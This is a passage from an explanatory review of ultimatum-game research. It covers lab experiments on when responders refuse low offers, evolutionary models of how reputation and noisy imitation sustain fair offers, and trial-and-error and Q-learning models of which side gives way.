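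Responders seemed to earn least in sessions where they refused around three-eighths of low offers, the rate at which a low offer stops being profitable for the proposer. They earned more where they refused very few or very many. Abbink and colleagues warn that they have too few sessions to be sure of this, but the pattern makes sense, because a moderately tough group loses money by refusing low offers but doesn't refuse enough of them to make them unprofitable.

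Responders can teach proposers when their responses are visible, but visibility also made equal offers less common. Proposers made the equal offer 35.7 percent of the time when they could see the responses and 49.8 percent when they could not. The difference was already there in the first round, before anyone had refused an offer. Abbink and colleagues suggest that proposers who expect feedback test responders with low offers, while those who expect none play safe.

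### The same opponent every round

When the same two people play every round, a responder who gives up a payoff by refusing an offer also benefits if the proposer learns from the refusal. One might expect such pairs to settle quickly on an even split and stop wasting rounds. *Learning (Not) To Yield* (Avrahami, Güth and colleagues, 2010) bases this expectation on an earlier experiment in which play moved towards fair splits even among strangers who changed partners at random, a tendency that a fixed partner seemed likely to strengthen.

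In Slembeck's *Reputations and Fairness in Bargaining* (1999), players who kept the same opponent behaved more competitively on average than players who changed opponents, and they failed to agree more often. Some players were "fair", as in earlier experiments, but a significant number were "tough". Slembeck concludes that the fairness seen in earlier experiments depended partly on their design, because players who met a new opponent every round could not build reputations.

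The result is less surprising given that the proposer can build a reputation too. A proposer who raises the offer after a refusal teaches the responder that refusing works, and a responder who accepts a low offer teaches the proposer that low offers work. With a fixed opponent, both lessons affect every remaining round, so both players have more reason to hold out. This is the war of attrition that Abreu and Gul describe. Avrahami and colleagues similarly explain that Slembeck's players stand firm early because they hope to profit from it later.

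Tham et al. (2021) studied only the responder's side of this contest. They recruited 199 people in Japan to play ten paid rounds of a mini-ultimatum game online, always as the responder and against the same opponent. The offers were 500 or 200 out of 1,000 coins. Participants believed that the opponent was a person, but it was a program that made the low offer in either all ten rounds or eight of them. The researchers told some participants that the proposer would decide round by round, and told the others that the proposer had fixed all ten offers in advance, so that no refusal could change them. In both conditions, refusing the low offer cost the proposer 800 coins, so participants who only wanted revenge could get it.

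Participants refused more low offers when they thought they could influence the proposer. In the fitted statistical model, a typical participant facing a proposer who was never fair would refuse about 49 percent of the time if the offers were fixed, and about 91 percent if they were not. The gap between the group averages was smaller because participants differed widely. Afterwards, participants who could influence the proposer reported a stronger wish to prevent further low offers, but not a significantly stronger wish to retaliate.

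Tham et al. also predicted that revenge would replace deterrence as the motive for refusing once responders became sure the proposer was nasty. They found no significant evidence of this in the refusals, although participants who were more certain reported a stronger wish to retaliate.

Abbink and colleagues paid participants for every point, but the difference they found between conditions is statistically fragile. Tham et al. found a clearer difference, but their participants had almost nothing at stake. They received 100 yen for taking part and another 15 yen if they collected more than 1,599 coins. Ten low offers came to 2,000 coins, so a participant who received only low offers could refuse two and still get the bonus. Both experiments nevertheless suggest that participants had mixed motives, since they refused many offers when refusing could not teach anyone and refused more when it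 could.

### When refusing costs days of wages

Refusing an offer may be easy when the whole sum is worth a few hours' pay. Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, therefore ran the game in Slovakia, where they could afford stakes that were large relative to local wages. Their 82 proposers and 82 responders played ten rounds, each against a different anonymous opponent, and learned only the results of their own games. Depending on the session, each pair divided 60, 300 or 1,500 Slovak crowns, or about 2.5, 12.5 or 62.5 hours of wages.

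Responders refused about 26 percent of offers below half at the lowest stakes, 16 percent at the middle stakes and 14 percent at the highest. Higher stakes reduced refusals by more than these percentages suggest, because proposers in higher-stakes sessions made more of the very low offers that responders usually refuse. The next table compares offers of similar size.

| Share offered to the responder | Refused at 60 crowns | Refused at 300 crowns | Refused at 1,500 crowns |
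|---|---|---|---|
| 45–49.5% | 9.6% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 40–44.5% | 23.7% | 12.5% | 4.9% |
| 35–39.5% | 40.7% | 9.7% | 0% |

The two zeros come from only 15 and 13 offers, but the direction is the same in all three rows. Slonim and Roth's statistical model, which uses all the offers below half, shows a similar pattern for lower offers. For an offer of 25 percent of the sum, it predicts that responders refuse 78 percent of the time at the lowest stakes and 33 percent of the time at the highest.

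Raising the stakes helps to separate refusals meant to earn more later from refusals meant to punish. If responders refused only to earn more later, multiplying all the amounts by 25 should change little, because it multiplies the cost of a refusal and the possible gain equally and leaves the condition for repeated refusal, δᵏ > c/(c + g), unchanged. The satisfaction of punishing someone need not grow in proportion to the money, so a taste for punishment can explain why people refuse less often when refusing is expensive. Risk aversion could also contribute, since a refusal gives up certain money for an uncertain gain.

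Even at the highest stakes, three responders each turned down an offer of 40 percent, giving up 600 crowns, or about 25 hours' wages. Responders also refused nine of the sixteen offers between 20 and 24.5 percent.

Slonim and Roth find no steady change in how often responders refused over the ten rounds, after accounting for offer size. Responders refused significantly less often in the tenth round, which may be an end effect or noise. Proposers did change, and those who started with an offer of at least 35 percent gradually lowered their offers at the middle and high stakes but not at the lowest. The responders' threat was weaker at high stakes from the start, and proposers learned this over time. A model of trial-and-error learning by Alvin Roth and Ido Erev predicts this kind of slow divergence from small initial differences.

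The experiment also explains why earlier studies found no effect of stakes on refusals. Slonim and Roth could not detect one either when they used only first-round data. They simulated their experiment 500 times with the effect built in, and first-round data revealed it in fewer than one in twenty simulations. Most offers are close to half, and responders seldom refuse such offers at any stakes, so detecting a difference takes many observations.

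Proposers can be stubborn too. One offered 5 points out of 1,000 in all ten rounds, and responders refused nine times. Slonim and Roth left this proposer out of their analysis of offers, but such people are close to the committed types in the theory, and a responder who meets one has little to gain from rejecting low offers in the hope of better ones.

### Who yields first

Repeated play moves towards unequal splits if responders start accepting low offers, because proposers then have no reason to raise them. If proposers raise their offers first, responders have no reason to lower their demands, and play moves towards equal splits. *Learning (not) to yield* (Avrahami, Güth and colleagues, 2013), the published version of the study mentioned above, followed this process over 100 rounds.

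The 128 participants in Jena had all played an ultimatum game before. They formed groups of four proposers and four responders, and were randomly re-paired within their group each round. The proposer chose an offer out of 10 while the responder chose an acceptance threshold, and both then saw the two numbers. Half of the participants also saw the median offer and threshold among the other pairs in their group, but this made little difference.

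The proposers yielded. Equal splits made up about 60 percent of choices at first and became more common over roughly the first fifty rounds. Over the whole experiment, proposers offered 4.97 on average and responders demanded 4.79. Much of this came from the 27 of 64 proposers and 21 of 64 responders who chose the equal split in every round.

Avrahami and colleagues explain the other players' behaviour by regret, which they measure as the extra money a player could have earned with a better choice. Suppose a proposer offers 3 and the responder's threshold is 5. The proposer could have kept 5 by meeting the threshold, and the responder could have had 3 by asking for less, so the failure pushes the proposer harder towards agreement than it pushes the responder. As long as thresholds do not exceed 5, a proposer whose offer fails misses out on at least 5, while the responder misses out on less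 than 5. A proposer can also regret being too generous. Offering 5 to a responder who would have taken 3 means missing out on 2, which pushes the next offer down.

For players whose choices varied, the correlation between regret in one round and the change in their choice in the next was about 0.5 for proposers and a little under 0.3 for responders. In the 2010 version, regret accounted for about 33 percent of the variation in proposers' changes and 15 percent in responders'. This is good evidence that proposers react more strongly to missed earnings. However, the researchers calculated regret from the payoffs and did not ask players how they felt, so the results are not direct evidence of an emotion. Players who move towards the choice that would have earned more last time would produce the same correlation whether or not they felt regret.

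The proposers also saw the responder's threshold, so they could match it the next time if the next responder seemed similar. In an ordinary ultimatum game, a proposer whose offer of 3 is rejected does not know whether 4 would have been enough. Without knowing the threshold, proposers might raise their offers more slowly or stop too early.

In the final rounds equal splits became much rarer, mainly because responders lowered their demands. Few proposers took advantage of this, perhaps because few expected it. If responders had insisted on 5 only because they valued fairness, they should have insisted on it in the last round too. Avrahami and colleagues therefore think that responders had been protecting a reputation. This is somewhat unexpected when partners are matched at random, and they cite a 2011 pooled analysis by David Cooper and Glenn Dutcher for the view that reputation then matters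 little or not at all. But each group had only four proposers, so a responder met the same ones many times.

Responders who become less demanding at the end are giving up a threat that no longer has a use, rather than one that has failed. The best evidence here on whether responders give up failed threats comes from the ordinary ultimatum game that Chlaß and Miettinen ran as a comparison for their commitment experiment. In each of sixteen rounds, players divided 12 euros with a new opponent. Proposers claimed more for themselves over time, while responders lowered the smallest offer they would accept by about 0.04 euros per round, or 0.6 euros in total. This decline is statistically clear but small. Responders became more willing to take moderately low offers, but they were far from willing to accept whatever they were offered.

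### Commitments before the offer

In the rest of their experiment, Chlaß and Miettinen let responders commit before the proposer made an offer. They divided the 288 participants equally among three versions of the game. In the comparison version, nobody could commit. In another, the responder could announce a minimum that the computer enforced, and in the last, both players could do this at the same time.

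No responder demanded the 10 euros that theory predicts. Commitments averaged about 6.4 euros and clustered around the even split. In the last round, they were still higher than the hidden thresholds in the comparison game, by 2.7 euros when only the responder could commit and by 2.4 euros when both players could. In the first case, commitments rose slightly with experience, while the hidden thresholds fell. People seem to hold on to a demand more readily when the other side can see it before making an offer.

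When only responders could commit, they earned about 2.3 euros more per round by the end than responders in the comparison game, while proposers earned about the same in both games. The responders' gain came from fewer failed deals, whereas theory predicts that it would come from proposers. Agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely, and each avoided failure saved 10 of the 12 euros, or about 2.1 euros per round on average. Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that responders earned more than proposers in this version, but their own comparison finds no significant difference.

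When both sides could commit, proposers had nothing to gain from committing but did so anyway. By the final rounds, almost everyone on both sides demanded 5 or 6 euros, and deals almost never failed. Deadlock from incompatible commitments, which is central to Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, largely disappeared because both sides aimed for the same obvious split.

A dislike of unequal outcomes does not fully explain these results. A responder who commits first has almost the same power as a proposer in the ordinary game, so this dislike should restrain both equally, yet proposers claimed much more. Chlaß and Miettinen prefer two other explanations. People may retaliate against a demand that leaves them few good options, and responders may avoid extreme demands because they expect this. Alternatively, people may care about equal opportunities as well as equal payoffs, and a moderate commitment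 lets the responder limit the proposer's power without taking it over. Answers to a test of moral reasoning lend some support to the second explanation, but the experiment does not decide between the two.

The computer enforced these commitments, so they were binding. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders chose both a minimum offer and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough to make the commitment credible, but responders often chose penalties that were too small.

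## Does reputation keep offers fair when successful strategies are copied?

The people in these experiments already had habits about which offers to refuse, and a laboratory session cannot show where those habits came from. Imitation is one possible source. If people tend to copy whoever does well, a habit of refusing low offers could spread or die out without anyone working out whether it is profitable.

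Evolutionary game theory models copying in a large population whose members each follow a fixed strategy. In a simple version by De Silva and Sigmund (2010), in *Public Good Games with Incentives*, players occasionally compare their average payoff with someone else's. If the other player earns more, they switch to that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The growth rate of a strategy's share is then proportional to its average payoff minus the population's average payoff. Under this rule, called the replicator equation, strategies that earn more than average become more common, even if no player reasons about the game. The same equation describes inheritance, where successful players leave more offspring. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), most game-theoretic work on fairness in the ultimatum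 game has relied on this kind of imitation.

### Why low offers win without information

Nowak and colleagues apply the replicator equation to the mini-ultimatum game. Every player is equally likely to be proposer or responder, so a strategy consists of an offer and an acceptance threshold. With possible offers of 5 and 2 out of 10, there are four strategies, which the table labels with the names De Silva and Sigmund use. Each cell gives the row player's total earnings from playing the column player once as proposer and once as responder. Nowak and colleagues set the high offer slightly below half, but the argument is the same with 5.

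| | Selfish | Mild | Fair | Paradoxical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (offers 2, accepts 2) | 10 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Mild (offers 5, accepts 2) | 7 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Fair (offers 5, refuses 2) | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Paradoxical (offers 2, refuses 2) | 8 | 13 | 5 | 0 |

The paradoxical strategy never earns more than the selfish one and sometimes earns less, so it dies out. A fair population resists selfish newcomers, because a selfish newcomer earns 5 where everyone else earns 10. But a mild newcomer also earns 10, because mild and fair players differ only in how they respond to low offers, and nobody makes one. The share of mild players can therefore grow by chance. Any stray low offer helps them further, because a mild player accepts the 2 that a fair player turns down.

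As shown earlier, a low offer earns the proposer more than a high one when fewer than 3/8 of the population would refuse an offer of 2. Selfish players then take over, and fair players cannot return, because a lone fair player among selfish ones earns 5, while each selfish player earns 10.

The result is the same when players can make any offer. Page and Nowak (2001), in *A Generalized Adaptive Dynamics Framework can Describe the Evolutionary Ultimatum Game*, simulated 100 players who started with random offers and acceptance thresholds, and both fell close to zero. Refusing an offer always lowers the responder's payoff, so thresholds drift down, and offers then fall too. Nowak and colleagues claim that trial-and-error learning would lead to the same outcome, although the players in their model only copy or inherit strategies.

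### When proposers can find out what a responder accepts

Now suppose that a proposer who would normally offer 5 sometimes learns, even without having met the responder, that the responder has accepted 2 before, and then offers only 2. Let *a* be the resulting drop in the average offer from high proposers to such a responder. If proposers find out one time in ten, *a* is 0.3.

A fair player then earns 10.3 against a mild one, who earns 9.7. Each still earns 10 against its own kind, so fair players earn 0.3 more in any mixture of the two. The mild players who previously undermined the fair population now die out for any *a* above zero.

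A selfish population is also stable, because a lone fair player refuses every offer and earns less than the rest. Fair players take over only if enough of them are present at the start. If everyone else is selfish and the sum to be divided is 1, the fraction of the population that must start out fair is h − *a*, where h is the high offer.

| Chance that a high proposer finds out | Average loss *a*, out of 10 | Share of fair players needed |
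|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 47% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 35% |
| 100% | 3.0 | 20% |

Fair players therefore win when the population starts as an equal mixture, provided *h* is less than 1/2 + *a*. Nowak and colleagues argue that random disturbances, such as occasional mutations, will then favour the fair outcome in the long run. In a large population, this outcome could take a very long time to arrive.

The fair outcome also depends on fair proposers taking advantage of people who accept low offers, which De Silva and Sigmund call "a touch of opportunistic selfishness". If fair proposers offered 5 to everyone, even players they knew would accept 2, mild players would lose nothing by being willing to accept less, and their numbers could drift upwards again.

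For the full range of offers, Nowak and colleagues simulated 100 players who each played about 50 games per generation in each role and left offspring in proportion to their earnings. A fraction w of the population heard about each accepted deal. Proposers offered the smaller of their usual amount and the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted, but about one time in ten they tried a slightly lower offer. When w was zero, offers and acceptance thresholds settled near zero. As w increased, both approached half of the sum, with thresholds slightly below offers. Playing more games per generation also made the splits fairer.

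Reputation makes demands rise in this model, but they stop at an even split largely because of one assumption. Nowak and colleagues allow only strategies whose offer and threshold add up to no more than the whole sum, because they think players should not demand more as responder than they keep as proposer. Under this rule, a population that accepts its own offers cannot have a threshold above half. Without it, they note, proposers who know every responder's threshold end up offering almost everything, because the responder in effect makes the offer.

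*Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (2014) also objects that a preference for high offers does not follow from reputation alone. If everyone uses the same strategy and accepts each other's offers, every player averages half of the sum whatever the offer is, because each is the proposer half of the time. This is correct for the population as a whole. But imitation depends on who earns more within a mixed population, and there a responder who accepts less also gets offered less, so reputation still keeps offers fair.

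### Would a reputation for rewarding do as well?

A responder could also encourage high offers by rewarding them. *Reward and Punishment in Minigames* (Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak, 2001) compares this with punishing low offers. It first shows that the mini-ultimatum game is a special case of a game with gifts and fines. Offering 5 instead of 2 is a gift of 3, and refusing 2 is a fine that costs the responder 2 and the proposer 8. If proposers sometimes learn which responders do not impose fines, the population has the two stable outcomes described above.

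In the reward version, the recipient of a gift can return part of it, which leaves both players better off than with no gift. Without information about who returns gifts, giving dies out. If players sometimes have this information, the population can cycle. While most recipients return something, givers benefit. Once most players give, recipients do better by keeping everything, and once few return anything, giving stops. A player known for returning gifts then receives a few, so returning them spreads again. The population can stay close to one strategy for a long time before switching to the next, and even its average behaviour over time may not settle.

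When everyone offers 5, responders who would refuse 2 never have to, so their willingness to refuse costs them nothing. Responders who reward generosity have to pay for every generous act even when this works, so they always earn less than players who keep the money.

Sigmund and colleagues conclude that punishment promotes cooperation much better than reward, and that both need reputation. However, the cycling in the reward game depends on the copying rule. Their paper cites a result by Ulrich Berger that the game almost always settles on a mixture of strategies if players occasionally switch to the best reply instead of copying a better-paid player. Gifts are still rare in that mixture if players seldom know each other's reputations.

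### Fair offers without any reputation

Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, obtain fair offers from players who know nothing about each other's past. Their population has only 100 members, who make mistakes about whom to copy. At each step, one randomly chosen player copies another player's strategy. The probability of copying a given player is proportional to exp(*s*π), where π is that player's average payoff and *s* is the strength of selection. When *s* is near zero, copying is almost random, and when *s* is large, players nearly always copy a top earner. With a small probability *u*, the chosen player instead picks a new offer and threshold at random.

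Under strong selection, offers and thresholds again fall close to zero. Under weaker selection, the most common strategy has a threshold well above zero and an offer higher than its threshold. Over a range of settings, the average offer is between 30 and 50 percent of the sum and the average threshold is between 20 and 35 percent. Rand and colleagues report the same ranges for experiments with people.

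Refusing a low offer can help a strategy spread because the proposer loses more than the responder. Suppose that some players offer 4 out of 10 and accept no less than 4, while the others offer 2 and accept no less than 2. When two players of different types meet and each proposes once, the offer of 4 is accepted and the offer of 2 is refused, so the more demanding player earns 6 and the other earns 4. Two players of the same type earn 10 each. In an equal mixture, the more demanding players average 8 and the others 7.

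A single demanding newcomer, however, earns 6 in a population where the others earn about 10. Demanding players therefore need luck to spread at first, and error-prone copying sometimes provides it. Once they make up more than 40 percent of the population, they earn more than the others. In earlier related work, Page and Nowak found that the population moved to nearly even splits when each player had to offer exactly what it demanded, even though copying was not especially noisy.

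The example also helps to explain how much the most successful players demand. When new strategies are rare, a population rarely contains more than two at once, so a strategy succeeds by doing well against a single rival. Take strategies that offer and demand the same share x of the sum. Such a strategy earns 1 − 2x more than a less demanding rival. Against a more demanding rival with share y, it earns 1 − 2y less. Averaged over all possible values of the rival's share, its lead is

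2x − 3x²,

which is greatest at x = 1/3. Demanding more than this beats a larger number of rivals, but by too small a margin. Rand and colleagues find that one-third is still best when offers and thresholds can differ.

When new strategies are very common, a player meets all kinds of opponent at once, and the best strategy is to offer half and accept anything. For intermediate cases, in a population of size N with N*u* greater than 1, Rand and colleagues derive the most common strategy under very weak selection:

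offer = (1 + N*u*)/(4 + 2N*u*), threshold = 1/(2 + N*u*).

At N*u* = 2, for example, the offer is 37.5 percent and the threshold 25 percent.

Average offers and thresholds between zero and half could be a blend of completely random copying, which would leave both at half, and strong selection, which would push both towards zero. Rand and colleagues reply that noise from random copying around a selfish optimum would leave the selfish strategy as the most common one, whereas in their simulations the most common strategy is fair. This is a good answer for selection of intermediate strength, but a weaker one for the calculation that gives one-third, because under the very weak selection it assumes, all strategies are almost equally common.

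Rand and colleagues also tested two predictions on 140 people, who each played one ultimatum game for 40 cents. People who found it harder to tell who is successful in daily life made higher offers and higher demands, as the model predicts for weak selection. People who thought first impressions were unreliable made higher offers but not significantly higher demands, as the model predicts for frequent random changes of strategy. The predicted effects were all significant (p-values from 0.016 to 0.031). However, two survey answers are a very indirect measure of the conditions in which someone's habits formed.

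Other models also leave out reputation. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) shows that, among agents with no memory, random fluctuations can allow players who refuse low offers to survive. In Gale and colleagues' model, offers are high when responders experiment more than proposers. In *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (2014), players choose with some randomness and may continue after a refusal, so responders can wait for a better offer.

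### What would separate the two explanations?

Reputation and noisy copying could both have contributed to human habits, and the usual experimental results fit either one. An experiment could separate them by independently varying whether proposers see what a responder has accepted from others and whether players see clearly how much everyone else earned.

If Nowak and colleagues are right, hiding the records of past deals should cause thresholds to fall towards zero over time. If noisy copying is enough, thresholds should stay well above zero without any records, and should rise when it becomes harder to see who earns most. Sigmund and colleagues point out that experimenters can easily manipulate reputations. Running the experiment long enough for copying to replace participants' existing habits would be difficult. Abbink and colleagues compared visible and hidden refusals, but their results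 do not settle which explanation is right, because their proposers never learned what a new responder had accepted before.

The two models also differ about demands above half. With full information and no limit on demands, reputation pushes demands well above half. With noisy copying, responders stop gaining from higher demands once they reach half. Chlaß and Miettinen's responders asked for only a little over half even when proposers saw their binding demands in advance, which is nearly full information. Something other than reputation, perhaps a shared idea of a fair split, seems to have held their demands down.

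### Repeated play with the same partner

Thresholds in these models stay fixed for a player's lifetime, so nobody drops a threat that has failed. Mandal and colleagues let players abandon failed threats. They pair proposers and responders, drawn from separate populations, for an uncertain number of rounds. In each round the proposer makes a high or low offer while the responder makes a high or low demand, and each can react to the other's last move.

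A reactive strategy specifies the probability that a player chooses high in the first round, after the other player chose high, and after the other player chose low. Mandal and colleagues focus on four strategies in which each of these probabilities is 0 or 1.

| Strategy | First round | After the other chose high | After the other chose low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | High | High | High |
| Complier | High | High | Low |
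| Anti-complier | High | Low | High |
| Unfair | Low | Low | Low |

None of them can get the responder more than half, so the model leaves out responders who extort the larger share.

Mandal and colleagues call the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − δ), the effective game length. To see why it matters, take offers of 5 and 2 and suppose that everyone is a complier, so that all offers and demands are 5. An unfair proposer then enters. In the first round the responder demands 5 and the offer of 2 fails. The responder then copies the low offer and settles for 2 in every later round. The unfair proposer gets nothing once and 8 from then on, an average of 8δ per round, while a complier proposer gets 5. Being unfair therefore pays when δ is above 5/8. With the sum set to 1 and a low offer of l, the critical value is

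δ_c = (1 − h)/(1 − l),

which corresponds to an effective length of (1 − l)/(h − l) rounds, or about 2.7 rounds in this example. The condition is the same as the earlier one for a proposer who holds out against a responder willing to refuse only once.

When the game is shorter than the critical length, two fair pairs of strategies can resist a small group of unfair proposers and unfair responders. In one pair both sides are compliers, and in the other the proposers are compliers and the responders are fair. At or above the critical length, only the pair with fair responders can resist. A fair responder refuses an offer of 2 in every round, so an unfair proposer earns nothing however long the game lasts.

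A longer game gives the responder more to gain from a better offer, but it also gives the proposer more rounds in which to profit once the responder gives in. Compliers give in after one refusal, so they are easy to exploit in all but the shortest games, and the critical length is only two or three rounds. Fairness in long games depends on responders who keep refusing. If they gave in only after four refusals, the critical length would be about nine rounds by the same calculation.

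Even fair responders can be replaced by complier responders. As long as every proposer is a complier, both types of responder receive 5 in every round. If a few unfair proposers appear, complier responders earn more than fair ones because they start accepting 2 in the second round. Once they have replaced the fair responders, unfair proposers can spread in games above the critical length. Mild players undermine the fair population in a similar way when proposers have no information. Mandal and colleagues confirm that complier proposers and fair responders cannot keep out a combination of unfair proposers and complier responders.

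Mandal and colleagues also simulated 100,000 generations of evolution, starting from an entirely unfair population and setting the low offer at 5 percent. When payoffs had only a weak effect on who reproduced, the length of the game made little difference. When payoffs had a stronger effect, fairness was less common in longer games, and in large populations it dropped sharply at the critical value, which is about 2.1 rounds at these offers. In populations of 50 at δ = 0.3, or about 1.4 rounds, the two fair pairs with complier proposers were the most common. At δ = 0.9, or 10 rounds, the pair of compliers had almost disappeared and unfair pairs had become more frequent. They contrast this with cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where reciprocal strategies typically need long games.

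Simultaneous moves are an acknowledged limitation of the model. No responder sees an offer of 2 before deciding whether to reject it, so the model does not test whether responders would carry out a threat to reject low offers. Proposers also see the responder's demand after every round. In the ordinary game, a responder who accepts 5 does not reveal whether they would have accepted 2, so a complier proposer would often have no demand to copy.

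## When both sides learn by trial and error, which one gives way?

Mandal and colleagues' compliers give in after one refusal because their strategy requires it. A trial-and-error learner has to learn from its own payoffs when to give in. Both sides get nothing after a failed offer, so the proposer could learn to offer more or the responder could learn to accept less. In some learning models, proposers raise their offers before responders lower their demands, as one might expect, since the proposer loses more than the responder when a low offer is refused. In others, the responder gives way first.

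### Learning from payoffs alone

Roth and Erev's 1995 model of trial-and-error learning uses one of the simplest rules for such games. Each action has a propensity, which is a positive number, and the player chooses an action with a probability equal to its share of the total propensity. After each round, the player adds the payoff to the propensity of the action it took.

A responder facing a low offer learns more slowly than the proposer because it has less at stake. Suppose a proposer has a propensity of 10 for offering 5 and the same propensity for offering 1. If it offers 5 and the responder accepts, the first propensity rises to 15, and the chance of another offer of 5 rises from 50 to 60 percent. Suppose a responder also has a propensity of 10 for accepting an offer of 1 and 10 for refusing it. If it accepts, its propensity to accept rises only to 11, and the chance that it accepts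 the next such offer rises from 50 to 52.4 percent.

A refusal adds nothing to either player's propensities. Low offers become less common after refusals only because equal splits keep earning the proposer 5. The responder refuses only because of the propensity it started with, which never grows, and each low offer it accepts makes it less likely to refuse later ones.

If responders accept an offer of 1 out of 10 half of the time, the offer earns the proposer 4.5 on average, compared with 5 for an even offer. The low offer earns more once the acceptance rate passes 5/9, or about 56 percent. A responder who starts with propensities of 10 for accepting and 10 for refusing passes this point after accepting three low offers. One who starts with 5 for accepting and 20 for refusing passes it after accepting 21. Both learn by the same rule, so their starting propensities determine how long the proposer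 has to discover that even offers earn more.

### How the race comes out on average

The replicator equation, introduced above as a model of copying, can also approximate trial-and-error learning. Gale and colleagues cite a proof of this by Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin for learning rules related to Roth and Erev's. Let x be the share of even offers among proposers who offer either 5 or 1, and y the share of responders who accept 1. Then

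growth of x = x(1 − x)(5 − 9y),

growth of y = y(1 − y)(1 − x).

The factor 5 − 9y is the extra profit from an even offer. The factor 1 − x is the responder's average gain from accepting 1, which shrinks as low offers become rare. If half of all offers are even and 20 percent of responders accept 1, the proposer's incentive to change is 3.2 and the responder's is 0.5.

Proposers need this advantage because responders keep learning to accept as long as anyone makes low offers. Dividing one equation by the other shows that x stays proportional to y⁵(1 − y)⁴, which peaks at y = 5/9. Play settles on even offers only if x reaches 1 before y reaches 5/9. If half of the offers are even at the start, this can happen only if no more than about 36 percent of responders initially accept 1. If 50 percent initially accept it, responders give way first, even though an even offer is the better choice at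 the start.

The limit also depends on learning speed, rising from 36 to 42 percent if proposers learn twice as fast as responders and falling to 29 percent if responders learn twice as fast. Learning quickly is a disadvantage because the faster side adapts to habits that the slower side has not yet lost. The size of the low offer matters little. The limit is about 34 percent with a low offer of 2 and 37 percent with a low offer of 4, compared with 36 percent with a low offer of 1, because a higher low offer tempts proposers less but also teaches responders to accept more quickly.

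Proposers therefore give way first if responders begin by refusing most low offers. The difference in losses makes this outcome easier to reach but does not guarantee it.

### What random mistakes do

Gale and colleagues applied the replicator equation to their game, in which two players divide a sum of 40. When every offer and every acceptance threshold was equally common at the start, play settled on an offer of 9. But under this equation unsuccessful strategies can almost die out, and once low offers have disappeared, responders lose nothing by being willing to refuse them. A more demanding test keeps every strategy in use.

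They therefore added noise by assuming that a small share η of each population misreads the game and learns a strategy suited to some other situation. If xᵢ is the share of proposers who offer i, πᵢ the payoff of that offer, π̄ the average payoff and θᵢ the share of misreaders who choose i, then

growth of xᵢ = (1 − η)xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄) + η(θᵢ − xᵢ).

Responders follow the same kind of equation with their own noise level. In the main calculations, misreaders choose every strategy equally often.

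| Relative noise | Final offer out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Responders at least ten times noisier | 9 |
| Both equally noisy | 7 |
| Proposers ten times noisier | 2 or 3 |
| Proposers at least a hundred times noisier | 1 |

Noise among proposers produces stray low offers, which responders learn to accept. Noise among responders spreads their thresholds out again, so some of them refuse low offers. When offers settle at 9, thresholds range from 1 to 9 and almost every offer is accepted. But a proposer who cut the offer from 9 to 1 would keep 39 instead of 31 if the responder accepted, so offers stay at 9 only if at least a fifth of responders would refuse an offer of 1.

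Gale and colleagues argue that responders are likely to be noisier than proposers, because people pay less attention when less is at stake. When they let each side's noise fall as the difference between its best and worst payoffs grew, responders were two to three and a half times as noisy as proposers. The final offer was 9 in all sixteen versions they tried.

Equal noise has a very different effect when only two offers are possible. In the mini-ultimatum game, the high offer gives each player 2, and the low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1. If both sides are equally noisy and the noise is small, only the low offer survives. For high offers to last, responders must be more than 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8, times as noisy as proposers. The same calculation for offers of 5 and 1 out of 10 gives a factor of about 18. Random mistakes push the acceptance rate for low offers towards 50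 percent, which in the 10-unit game is close to the 56 percent at which low offers become more profitable for the proposer.

The full game is probably more forgiving because it has many intermediate offers. A proposer who lowers an offer from 7 to 6 gains only 1 out of a possible 34, so a few refusals make the cut unprofitable. In the two-offer game, switching to the low offer raises the proposer's payoff by half, so many more responders must refuse to deter it.

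The outcome also depends on how long the agents have been learning. From the same evenly mixed start, offers quickly reach 7 or 9 at every noise level that Gale and colleagues tried. Where proposers are much noisier, offers later decline to 1, but someone who watched only the early rounds would conclude that refusals had worked for good. Roth and Erev reported similar long pauses near outcomes that are not subgame-perfect, and suggested that laboratory data on the ultimatum game come from this middle stage of learning.

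The Best Shot game provides some evidence for this account. One player decides how much to pay towards something that benefits both, and the other then decides how much to add. Each would prefer the other to pay. Experiments by Vesna Prasnikar and Alvin Roth found that play in this game came close to the subgame-perfect outcome, while play in the ultimatum game did not. In the simplified version that Gale and colleagues analyse, a first player who pays gets 0.4, while one who pays little gets 3.7 if the second player gives way and nothing otherwise. Paying little is therefore more profitable for the first player as long as the second gives way more than 11 percent of the time. To prevent this, the second player would have to carry out the threat not to give way almost every time, and ordinary learning soon weakens that threat.

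Gale and colleagues admit that their model is hard to refute, because the modeller has to choose the starting behaviour and the kind of mistakes to suit each experiment. Starting conditions can determine the outcome. If all responders begin with a threshold of 3 and offers begin anywhere from 1 to 24, offers end at 3. Gale and colleagues warn readers not to attach importance to the figure of 9 out of 40, which depends on the details. Their more general finding is that learning can stop far from the subgame-perfect offer even when mistakes are very rare.

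### Learners that take the future into account

Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run value, so a player using it can learn that refusing now might bring a better offer later, which a learner that counts only immediate payoffs cannot. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply Q-learning in *Decoding fairness* to two players who repeatedly divide a sum of 1, taking turns as proposer.

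In each round, the proposer chooses an offer of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 while the responder chooses a threshold from the same three numbers. Each player bases its choice on the state, which is the previous round's offer and threshold, so there are nine possible states. Each player has one table of estimates for proposing and another for responding, with a row for each state and a column for each action. The player normally takes the action with the highest estimate in the current state's row, but 1 percent of the time it picks at random.

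After taking action a in state s, the player receives a payoff π and arrives in a new state s′. It then replaces the old estimate Q(s, a) with

(1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in the new state's row. The learning rate α sets how far one round moves the estimate. At 0.1 the player keeps nine-tenths of the old value, and at 0.9 it keeps only a tenth. The discount factor is γ.

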